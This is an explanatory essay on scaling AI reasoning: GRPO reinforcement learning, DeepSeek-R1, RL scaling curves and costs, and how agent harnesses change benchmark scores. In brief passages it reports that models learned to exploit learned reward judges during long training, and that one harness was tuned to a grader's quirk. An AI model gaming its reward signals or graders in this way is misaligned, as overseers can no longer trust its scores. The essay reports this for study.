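Let π(o|q) be the probability that the model writes the answer o to the question q, and let r(o) be the reward for that answer. The expected reward J is the sum of π(o|q) r(o) over all possible answers, and its gradient is

∇J = Σ π(o|q) r(o) ∇ log π(o|q).

This is called the policy gradient, where the "policy" is the set of probabilities with which a system chooses what to do. It is an average over the model's own answers, so developers can estimate it by sampling some of them. Training then makes each sampled answer more likely in proportion to its reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the wrong answers have no effect, as in STaR.

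Subtracting the same number b from every reward doesn't change this average, because Σ π(o|q) ∇ log π(o|q) is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. But it makes the estimate from a small sample much less noisy if b is close to the model's usual score on the question. Training then also makes wrong answers less likely. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, the critic, to estimate b. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without the critic and compares several answers to the same question. One round works like this:

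1. The model writes G answers to a question, sampling at random.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward.
3. The training program calculates how far each reward is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. This is the answer's advantage: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).
4. Training adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage.
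5. The updated model goes on to new questions.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at 4,738 × 6,291 and gets two right. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8) = √0.1875, or about 0.43. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The two increases balance the six decreases. Other results give different advantages:

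| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes much more weight, which partly corrects STaR's underweighting of hard questions. For a question that the model solves one time in twenty, the division multiplies STaR's weight by 1/√(0.05 × 0.95), or about 4.6. The exact hidden-variable formula would multiply it by 20.

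Every token in an answer is assigned the same advantage, so if a correct solution contains a pointless detour, training makes the detour more likely too. This should average out over many answers, since detours also appear in wrong ones, but the need for averaging is one reason the method requires so many attempts.

The full objective has two safeguards. Let ρᵢ be the probability of answer i under the current weights, divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training maximises the average over the group of

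min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD.

The clip function holds ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, making a good answer more than 20% more likely brings no further gain, so one lucky sample can't change the model too much. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for moving.

### Groups that are all right or all wrong

If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The question then affects the weights only through the small penalty for moving away from the reference copy.

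If the model solves a question with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

The chance that at least one of sixteen answers is correct falls from 56%, the earlier figure for a model that succeeds one time in twenty, to 1.6% for a model that succeeds one time in a thousand. The base model must therefore succeed sometimes for checkable rewards to improve it, and that ability must come from pretraining or worked examples.

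Developers have practical ways to deal with this. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) got better results by leaving uninformative groups out of the calculation and permanently dropping any problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time. *CoScale-RL* (2026) describes keeping unsolved problems out of RL and collecting more worked solutions for them until the model can solve them. These remedies are sensible, though the one in *CoScale-RL* brings back the worked examples that RL was supposed to make unnecessary.

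*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examines the same dependence in chess models that first learned from records of human games and then improved through RL. Longer pretraining kept raising pass@k when k was large. Researchers disagree about whether RL can add abilities that the base model lacks entirely, but either way, "scale" in this argument has to include pretraining.

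### o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024), which announced its o1 model, gave the first public evidence that the approach works on a large scale. It included two charts of accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. Accuracy rose steadily with the amount of RL in one chart and with the time the model spent on each problem in the other. Both charts had a logarithmic horizontal axis, so each equal improvement took several times as much computation as the last.

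On the 2024 exam, GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems (a table in the appendix gives 9.3%). o1 solved 74% with one answer per problem, 83% by taking the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, interprets this as the search half of Sutton's lesson, saying that OpenAI had found a way to scale search without an explicit search algorithm by training the model to search within its chain of thought.

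OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further for programming contests. On the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, it scored 213 points with the usual 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold, without any method for choosing which answers to submit. The model could evidently already produce gold-medal solutions, but not often enough within the 50-submission limit. RL should help most in this situation, because a verifier can identify the rare successes and training can make them common.

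OpenAI didn't publish its algorithm, but DeepSeek described its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), later published in *Nature*. The most informative part is an experiment called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in which DeepSeek trained a base model by RL alone, with no worked solutions to imitate at that stage.

DeepSeek told the model only to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. A program awarded points for a correct result and for using the markers. DeepSeek avoided a neural network as the judge because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long training.

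Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The model went through the collection of questions 1.6 times, which implies roughly 208,000 different questions. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the model took the most common of 16 answers.

The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often. DeepSeek attributes the growth in length solely to the model's own adaptation, but the engineers also controlled the maximum length. When they doubled it to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both length and accuracy jumped.

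R1-Zero is strong evidence that a simple reward can produce sophisticated reasoning. It is weaker evidence that nothing else is needed. The model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so for the released model, R1, DeepSeek added several more stages:

- It first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
- It added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance.
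- It trained the model on a mixture of reasoning and other data, including writing.
- In a final round of RL, it used learned judges of helpfulness and safety, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them if training went on longer.

The verifiable reward was enough for mathematics and code, and DeepSeek used added techniques for most of the rest.

### A curve with a ceiling

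According to Khatri and colleagues, the RL for R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), only 3.75% of the computation used in pretraining. There was obviously room to do more. They spent over 400,000 GPU-hours of their own on finding out what more would buy, mostly on a model with eight billion parameters and mathematics problems. They describe the result with an S-shaped curve:

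R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is the computation spent on RL and R(C) is the share of correct answers on problems held out of training. R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total improvement, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 21%, its ceiling is 61%, B is 1 and C_mid is 5,000 GPU-hours. It reaches 41% after 5,000 GPU-hours, 53% after 20,000, 58.6% after 80,000 and 60.4% after 320,000, so the last fourfold increase in compute adds less than two points.

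Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run and used it to predict the second half. In their longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, the predictions were close. Such predictions help a developer choose between methods before paying for a large run, because some methods that were ahead at first levelled off at lower performance. Khatri and colleagues count that as an instance of the bitter lesson.

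But several changes that raised the ceiling were ordinary engineering. During RL, one program generates the answers and another updates the weights, and small rounding differences between them distort the calculation. Using more precise arithmetic in the final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Changing the update formula also made a large difference. Other details, such as whether to divide by the standard deviation of the group, hardly mattered. With all the best choices in place, undoing any one of them changed the ceiling very little and mostly slowed training.

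The formula assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, and changing either can move the ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and beat the smaller one's best score with a sixth of the RL computation. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. More RL on the same model and problems is therefore not enough, even in mathematics. Supporters of the fourth position have to mean scaling the model, the problems and the length of reasoning together, as most of them probably do.

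### What it costs

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord says he thinks this kind of scaling will soon be too expensive. He works mainly from OpenAI's two charts for o1. Their compute axes have no numbers, but both seem to cover a factor of about 100. Over that range, more inference compute raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for RL is roughly half as steep, so a rise from 20% to 80% would take four factors of ten instead of two, or 10,000 times as much RL.

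A straight line through 33% and 66% gives a factor closer to 4,000, so the 10,000 figure is very approximate. But OpenAI's later chart for o3 shows a similar trend, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL grew 10,000-fold.

RL was nevertheless cheap to scale at first, because laboratories started with so little of it. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pretraining. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11, a factor of 5.5. After that, each tenfold increase in RL raises the total nearly tenfold. A chart from xAI suggested that RL had come to cost as much as pretraining with its Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord expected the other leading laboratories to reach the same point soon, with perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 before cheap scaling ended.

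He also estimated that it would take roughly a million times as much RL to match the improvement from one generation of GPT models to the next, which took about 100 times as much pretraining. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing each of its 200,000 chips with five data centres. In the abstract of a preprint version, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, he concludes that most further gains from RL will have to come from longer reasoning, which users pay for every time they run the model.

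Ord's point about the small starting base is convincing, and it doesn't depend on the exact slope. His estimate of a million is much less reliable, because it combines rough exchange rates from different sources and assumes that a given improvement will keep requiring as much compute as it did with o1 and o3. Experiments by Khatri and colleagues give a reason to doubt that assumption, since better methods and larger models got more from the same amount of RL. But those gains came from techniques and pretraining, so they support the fourth position only if one defines "scale" very broadly.

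### Scaling results from 2026

In April 2026 Meta claimed "smooth, predictable gains" from RL on its Muse Spark model, supporting the claim with its own charts. One shows pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems rising in proportion to the logarithm of training steps, with no sign of levelling off. Another shows accuracy on problems held out of training, a better test of how the model handles new ones.

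A straight-line trend doesn't rule out a ceiling, because the middle of an S-shaped curve is almost straight. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of two training runs and often found little difference between the fits. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning.

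Tests of this kind on language models have reached only two or three times the computation used to fit the curve, which is tiny compared with the factors in Ord's argument. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) reached 100 times, though with small networks that play two computer games. They compared agents on the same game levels and gave each an Elo rating, as in chess. Ratings rose by about 240 points in one game and 224 in the other for each tenfold increase in computation. On the usual chess scale, an agent with that lead would beat its rival on nearly four levels in five. Average game scores were much harder to predict, because points don't rise evenly as an agent learns.

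Their largest run set a record in Craftax, the harder of the two games. But they also found that, over part of the range they tested, the best network size fell as computation grew. They link this to a known problem in RL, where an agent that has become good at one part of a task collects mostly experience of that part and learns the rest slowly. They therefore argue that no scaling law can hold for arbitrary environments. This counts against a plan that relies on thousands of different environments, although scaling averaged over many environments may be smoother than scaling in any one of them.

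### Whether training carries over to new tasks

Companies are already spending heavily on the bet that scale and checkable rewards are enough. In February 2026 Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which prepares training data for several large laboratories, said that more than half of its training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) treats this as a sign of where the whole field is going. That shift is plausible, but Scale AI sells this work and has an interest in saying so, and its orders don't measure how laboratories divide their computation.

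To train a model to use banking websites, the company's staff build environments that cover almost every step a customer might take. This is the piecemeal work that Ng described, and doing so much of it makes sense only if the skills don't carry over very far. Rane told Kantrowitz that some generalisation happens but that there are "fundamental limitations", and this is more credible because he sells RL.

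Controlled experiments also give mixed results. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, one from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many tasks outside mathematics and code, one improved where the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training made it better at programming, but not at everything else. Success in the training subject is therefore a poor guide to performance in other subjects. But these models have only 12 to 14 billion parameters and trained in one or two subjects, so the results don't rule out broader gains from training on thousands of environments.

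Patel calls it an open empirical question whether generalisation would become strong enough if laboratories spent a trillion dollars on environments instead of billions. His doubts partly concern work that is hard to repeat or check, such as building a company. He also cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a model trained on short texts may do worse on long ones. Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark, and it is thin evidence about RL. But if skill at short tasks doesn't carry over to long ones, developers will have to train on tasks that take weeks, and GRPO needs a group of attempts at each task.

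## Do the tools and instructions built around a model lose their value as models improve?

A model that could keep itself on track for weeks would presumably need less help from the code around it, so one prediction is that harnesses will become unnecessary. A harness contains its designer's ideas about how to do a task, and if *The Bitter Lesson* is right, such ideas help for a while and then get in the way. Rodionov presents the hypothesis that, for agents, a strong enough model may work out useful procedures itself and leave developers little to add.

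The opposite prediction is that each stronger model makes new harnesses worth building. For example, a system that divides a six-hour job among several copies of a model is useless while the model can't reliably do ten minutes of work. It becomes useful only when the model is nearly good enough to do the whole job alone.

An ideal test of these predictions would change the harness while keeping the model fixed, then repeat this with a stronger model. Most published comparisons do only the first step.

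### From a prompt format to a trained skill

In 2022 the usual way to give a model tools was to describe them in the prompt. In ReAct, the best-known format, the model alternates between writing a thought and an action, such as a search, and reads each result before its next thought. To find out which of two rivers is longer, the model might write that it needs both lengths, search for one, read the result, search for the other, and compare them. This works with any model that can follow the format, but the model hasn't been trained to use tools this way.

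Toolformer (2023) trained tool use into the model's weights. Its developers wrote a few demonstrations for each tool and had the model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text. They ran the calls, kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on the text containing those calls. The model therefore generated nearly all of its own examples. However, calls that help predict text don't always help finish a task.

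Reinforcement learning in which the model uses tools during training, as in the earlier example of a model with a calculator, deals with that by rewarding the outcome. Search-R1, a 2025 system, trains a model this way to answer questions with a search engine. The model still follows ReAct's cycle of thought, action and result, but it now learns from its own successes when to search and what to search for.

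By 2026 training covered other parts of the harness too. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its models are trained with their private reasoning kept in the conversation and with compaction, which replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a summary. ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent, work the same way. This complicates comparisons of harnesses, since a model trained in one may do badly in another simply because the second lacks something the model learned to rely on.

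### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to find out how each game works and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it takes, compared with human players.

In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction for long games. Neither harness contains hints about the games.

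The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 for the whole test instead of $26,000. The harness affected the score much more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, far above its best result in the Standard harness.

OpenAI had already reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and switching on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a harness that suits its own models, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra confirm the effect.

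People can reasonably prefer either score. ARC Prize wants a test that is identical for all companies, and believes that a future general AI should be able to win with only its own notes. Someone who wants to know what Astra can do in practice will care more about its score with the harness it trained for. But scores from different harnesses should not be compared with each other. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like improvement, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still enormous and came from the model.

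The gain from keeping the model's reasoning was 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 for Astra, so it did not shrink, although the two tests used different games. This favours the second prediction, but only for a general kind of memory that OpenAI also uses in training.

### One instruction and one rule

Rodionov's experiments from autumn 2026 come closest to the ideal comparison, because he tried the same harnesses on models of different strength. His general agent is Codex with a file system, a command line and Python. He used it unchanged on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, 106 mazes from the AGI Maze benchmark, and the 89 practical command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench.

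In the basic version, Codex has a standing instruction to continue until it has finished. Rodionov replaced just that instruction with one to continue while confident, but otherwise to "stop and report it back to me before taking further action". Nobody reads the report. Instead, a script replies, reminding Codex of the goal and suggesting that it reread the task description if necessary, and Codex continues.

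He then changed one rule. The description of ARC-AGI-3 already tells the agent to restart a level after losing it and to avoid restarting otherwise. In this version, the agent may not restart at all, and the script does it whenever the game is over. For comparison, Rodionov also ran an agent built for ARC-AGI-3, which sorts its records by level and attempt and has to keep a written description of how the game works. It gets no extra facts about the games. These are the average scores:

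| Model and reasoning effort | Basic | New instruction | Plus scripted restarts | Built for ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

The new instruction raised scores by 1.4 to 7.3 points. The scripted restarts closed 34% to 60% of the remaining gap to the specialised agent, a large share for a rule that the agent had already read.

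Whether specialisation lost its value depends on the measure. The specialised agent's lead over the basic one fell from 26 points with the weakest setup to 8 with the strongest. But with the strongest setup, the basic agent had only about 10 points left to gain, and specialisation supplied 79% of them, compared with 35% of the possible gain with the weakest. Those last points may matter most to a user who needs an agent that almost never fails.

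However, a newer model without the specialised harness could match an older model with it. At extra-high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.8% in the basic harness, almost the same as GPT-5.5 had scored in the specialised one. It used about a quarter as many tokens, weighted roughly by price. Anyone who built the specialised harness for GPT-5.5 would have had an advantage for one generation of models, and could then have regained it by moving the harness to the new model.

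Outside ARC-AGI-3, the new instruction helped less. On AGI Maze, it raised the average score in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.2 points, even though Rodionov had not used the mazes to develop it. On Terminal-Bench, the changes ranged from −1.5 to +2.3 points. Each average comes from only two or three runs, so the small differences may well be noise.

The new instruction raised scores on the games, but it also used 2% to 52% more weighted tokens on ARC-AGI-3 and 7% to 40% more on AGI Maze. Rodionov notes that his experiments don't show whether the agent uses its information better or just thinks for longer or at more useful moments. His figures suggest that extra thinking doesn't explain the whole gain, at least with the newer model. With GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort, the scripted restarts added 7 points and used 11% more tokens. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, they added 11 points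 but tripled the cost.

AGI Maze also provided some evidence for the second prediction. Rodionov let the agents practise on seven tutorial mazes before the scored maze. This lowered the scores of both GPT-5.5 agents at both levels of effort, but raised those of both GPT-5.6 Sol agents at extra-high effort. At maximum effort, one of the Sol agents improved slightly and the other got slightly worse. A stronger model may benefit from practice that only distracts a weaker one.

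### What kind of help matters most

Combining these results with OpenAI's gives four scores for the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, on the same 25 games. It scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning. In Codex, where it also had files and Python, it scored 89.6%, and the specialised agent reached 97.9%. OpenAI and Rodionov presented the games somewhat differently and set their own limits, so comparisons between their figures are approximate. Even so, about nine-tenths of the difference between the lowest and highest scores came from memory, files and the ability to run programs, none of which is specific to these games.

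With those facilities, a strong model can build much of the specialised part itself. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness where it could run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to model the moving patrols. It then wrote a fourth to check its predictions against what happened in the game. In an older harness, a person would have had to think of these programs and write them. This is what Rodionov's hypothesis predicts, but it depends on the harness giving the model somewhere to write and run programs.

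### Other comparisons

The performance of older models depended heavily on the choice of harness. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading open-source harnesses, all using the 2024 model GPT-4o, on 300 reported bugs from real software projects. The best solved 147, and the others solved between 102 and 119. Together they solved 184 different bugs, but only 52 were solved by all five.

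Hao and colleagues conclude that the model could solve 37 bugs with a different harness that it failed to solve with the best one. This probably overstates the effect of the harness, because sampling is random and five runs of a single harness would also solve more bugs in total than one run. The difference between 102 and 147 is better evidence, since it compares single harnesses.

Specialised harnesses were still usually more accurate than general ones in 2025. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 attempts. On two of the benchmarks, they tried the same 12 model setups in a general harness and in one designed for the task. The specialised harness was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing the results of scientific papers and in 11 of 12 on fixing software. The general harness was cheaper in 20 of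 the 24. The best harness also depended on the model. Of two harnesses for using websites, one worked better with Anthropic's models and the other with OpenAI's.

Part of an advantage like this can come from designing the harness with knowledge of the test. After paying for their runs, Kapoor and colleagues discovered that the prompt of one specialised harness, for airline customer service, included examples from the benchmark. They had to discard that harness.

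Results with newer models conflict. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial coding products with the plain harnesses METR normally uses. METR repeatedly resampled its results to see how far chance could explain the differences. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 beat the plain harness in 50.7% of the samples, while Codex with GPT-5 did so in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there was no sign that the products' extra engineering helped on these tasks.

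On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, by contrast, the same model's score varies widely with its harness. The blog post *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code, 74.7% in a harness called Terminus-KIRA and 81.8% in another called ForgeCode. The results probably conflict because developers can tune their harnesses to a leaderboard, while nobody had designed Claude Code or Codex for METR's tasks. Leaderboard results therefore show how much a harness can add when someone tunes it to a particular test, which is probably more than users will gain on their own work. Newer models have also made this tuning less necessary. Rodionov's general agent scored between 79% and 87% on a later version of Terminal-Bench without special preparation.

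A harness may affect how many tokens a model uses more than how often it succeeds. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a 2026 conference paper, found that some harnesses used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. For any one model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points. Each harness also tended to fail in its own way, whichever of the two models it ran, so a stronger model won't necessarily make up for a badly designed harness.

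### Taking parts out

Developers who maintain harnesses have to decide which parts are still worth keeping. An engineer at Anthropic wrote in 2026 that prompts and harness design had raised Claude's performance well above its baseline, but that both eventually "hit ceilings". InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) describes his next harness, in which one agent plans, one writes the application and one evaluates it, in sessions lasting several hours.

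The same work also led to parts of the harness being removed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed what Anthropic calls context resets, in which a fresh agent takes over the job with a written handover. According to a second-hand summary, BestHub's *From Code Writing to Continuous Development*, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were steady enough to continue with automatic compaction instead. The summary recommends checking the harness after every new model, because each part rests on an assumption about what the old model couldn't do.

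Anthropic therefore removed a part that made up for a weakness and added one that let the model attempt longer jobs, which suggests that both predictions are right about different parts of a harness. So a harness can stay as large as before while almost everything in it changes. Whether harnesses seem temporary or as important as ever may depend on whether someone looks up last year's components or works on a current harness.

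### Harnesses that models write

If harnesses keep changing, a model could redesign them. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), or ADAS, treats an agent as a program. A "meta-agent" writes a new program, tests it on sample tasks, adds it to a collection if it scores well, and uses the collection to write the next one. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a coding agent instead edits its own code, and the variants that do well on programming tests become starting points for further changes.

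This is search guided by a score, as Sutton recommends, but it has been expensive for what it delivers. Hao and colleagues report that producing a single design with ADAS for one set of puzzles costs about $500, using only 20 sample tasks. In their tests on 13 sets of tasks, ADAS's agents averaged 55.6%, below the 59.3% from simply asking the model to reason step by step.

Their system, ReCreate, gives the designer more information. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the full record of each attempt, identifies why it succeeded or failed, and edits the prompt, tools, workflow and memory of a weaker model, GPT-5 mini. It then merges the changes from several tasks, leaving out any that help with only one. The average rose to 66.2%, and ReCreate cost 36% to 82% less than ADAS.

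One of its discoveries illustrates what such a system learns. On some software tasks, the agent had fixed the bug and passed the tests, then saved its work in the normal way with a "commit". The grading program looked only for uncommitted changes, found none and recorded a failure. Adding a check before submission raised the success rate by more than 2%, but the check relies on knowledge about this grading program and would have no value anywhere else. A model that was better at programming couldn't have avoided the failure through that skill alone.

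Hao and colleagues say that ReCreate beats human-designed agents, but the human designs in their main comparison are general prompting methods, such as reasoning step by step or revising one's own answer. That comparison doesn't include specialised harnesses like the five in their GPT-4o comparison. The most relevant result here is that when GPT-5 mini wrote the harnesses instead of Claude Opus 4.5, they did worse than the human designs in most subjects. A model has to be fairly strong to write a good harness, so better models may replace human designers before they make harnesses unnecessary.

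### Help that ends with training

*AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats the help as temporary. It trains small models by reinforcement learning, with a stronger model, GPT-5.5, as their teacher. After every ten training steps, the teacher reads records of the student's attempts, identifies what is going wrong, and writes advice into some of the student's training prompts. In a simulated household, for example, the student often put away one object when the task called for two, so the teacher added a strategy for finding and placing the second. In mathematics, the teacher can also reveal the beginning of a solution. The student gets none of this help during testing.

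GRPO learns nothing from a question when every attempt fails, and advice makes that less likely. Suppose a student model solves a problem 2% of the time. A group of eight attempts then has a 15% chance of containing both right and wrong answers. If advice raises the success rate to 40%, that chance rises to 98%. The student can learn from its successes and may later solve such problems without the advice.

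When tested without help, the students did better than similar models trained by reinforcement learning alone. They succeeded on 93.9% of household tasks, compared with 86.7% for the other models, and correctly answered 46.1% of questions that require a search engine, compared with 42.1%. In mathematics, the gain was between 1.4 and 2.0 points. The teacher, GPT-5.5, has far more knowledge than the students, and the other models had no access to it in training, so some of the gain may come from that knowledge and not from the timing of its advice.

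But the timing of the advice clearly mattered. On the household tasks, the student scored 8.1 points lower when trained with a fixed set of advice from an earlier system than when trained with none. Giving the teacher's advice on every task, instead of at most half of them, also led to worse results than giving none. When Zhang and colleagues stopped testing new advice before using it, success fell to 79.8%. Advice that stays in place while the student improves can therefore do harm, as Sutton predicted of built-in knowledge in general.

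Where the help consists of advice, the general method is winning. Models can increasingly work out procedures for themselves, write them for weaker models, or absorb them in training, and a hand-written version may last only one generation of models. Techniques that give a model something it can't produce by thinking have lasted much better. Zhang and colleagues' students lose the teacher's advice when they are tested, but those answering search questions keep the search engine. Training can teach a model with three billion parameters how to search, but Houliston and colleagues use a counting argument to show that it can't fit everything the search might find into the model's weights.

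## Have simpler learned mechanisms replaced the added techniques?

If training can replace a designer's advice, it might also replace some of the components that designers build into the model. Researchers have proposed learned replacements for written reasoning, for the fixed vocabulary of tokens, for the summaries and notes that keep track of a long task, and for next-token prediction. All four replacements work in the laboratory, at least on a small scale. Leading developers appear to have adopted only part of one, and they use it alongside the technique it was meant to replace.

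### Reasoning without words

A model that reasons in writing has to reduce the numbers in its last layer to a single token before it can continue. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which skips this step and feeds the numbers straight back into the first layer as the next input. The model does this a fixed number of times, then returns to words for the answer. No random choice interrupts the chain, so training can use the error in the answer to adjust every thought that led to it.

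A list of numbers can also represent several possible next steps at once. In one logic puzzle about invented creatures, the model had to find a chain of facts starting from "Alex". After one thought, the most probable next step was "lempus", at 0.33. After two, it was "rorpus", at 0.87, which the model could only have reached through a different first step. A model that had already written "lempus" could not have switched to that path.

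The experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019:

| Method | School word problems (GSM8K) | Logic puzzles (ProsQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's training, with filler tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Coconut's training, with no thoughts at all | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Coconut without the gradual training | 14.4% | 76.1% |

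Coconut's large lead over written reasoning on the puzzles comes almost entirely from its training, which starts with written solutions and removes them one step at a time, much as Bai and colleagues did with multiplication. A model trained the same way but without the thoughts scores nearly as well. The thoughts do help on the word problems, but written reasoning still scores higher there. When training doesn't start with written solutions, Coconut does no better than answering immediately.

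Later latent methods have closed more of the gap with written reasoning. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) reports that earlier latent methods did worse than written reasoning above a billion parameters, and that the gap widened as models grew. Its method, LOTUS, puts a block of blank positions between the question and the answer and runs the whole model over all of them several times. During training, each position must end up predicting one token of a worked solution. With three billion parameters, LOTUS comes within a point of written reasoning on GSM8K. It finishes the reasoning 2.5 times as fast when the worked solutions are bare equations and 6.9 times as fast when they are sentences. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the model repeatedly refines a workspace of fixed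 size, and reports the shortest delay of any method tested.

These figures measure waiting time. LOTUS works on many positions at once, so it can save time without saving as much computation. It also needs a worked solution for every training question. A laboratory could get these solutions from a model that had learned to reason by RL, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did, but LOTUS would then be compressing written reasoning that had already been discovered through RL.

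### Looping the layers

LOTUS relies on an older idea, the looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model, which uses some of its layers more than once before it produces a token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer network that sends the output of layer 3 back to layer 2. The data might pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, which is eight layers of processing from four layers of weights.

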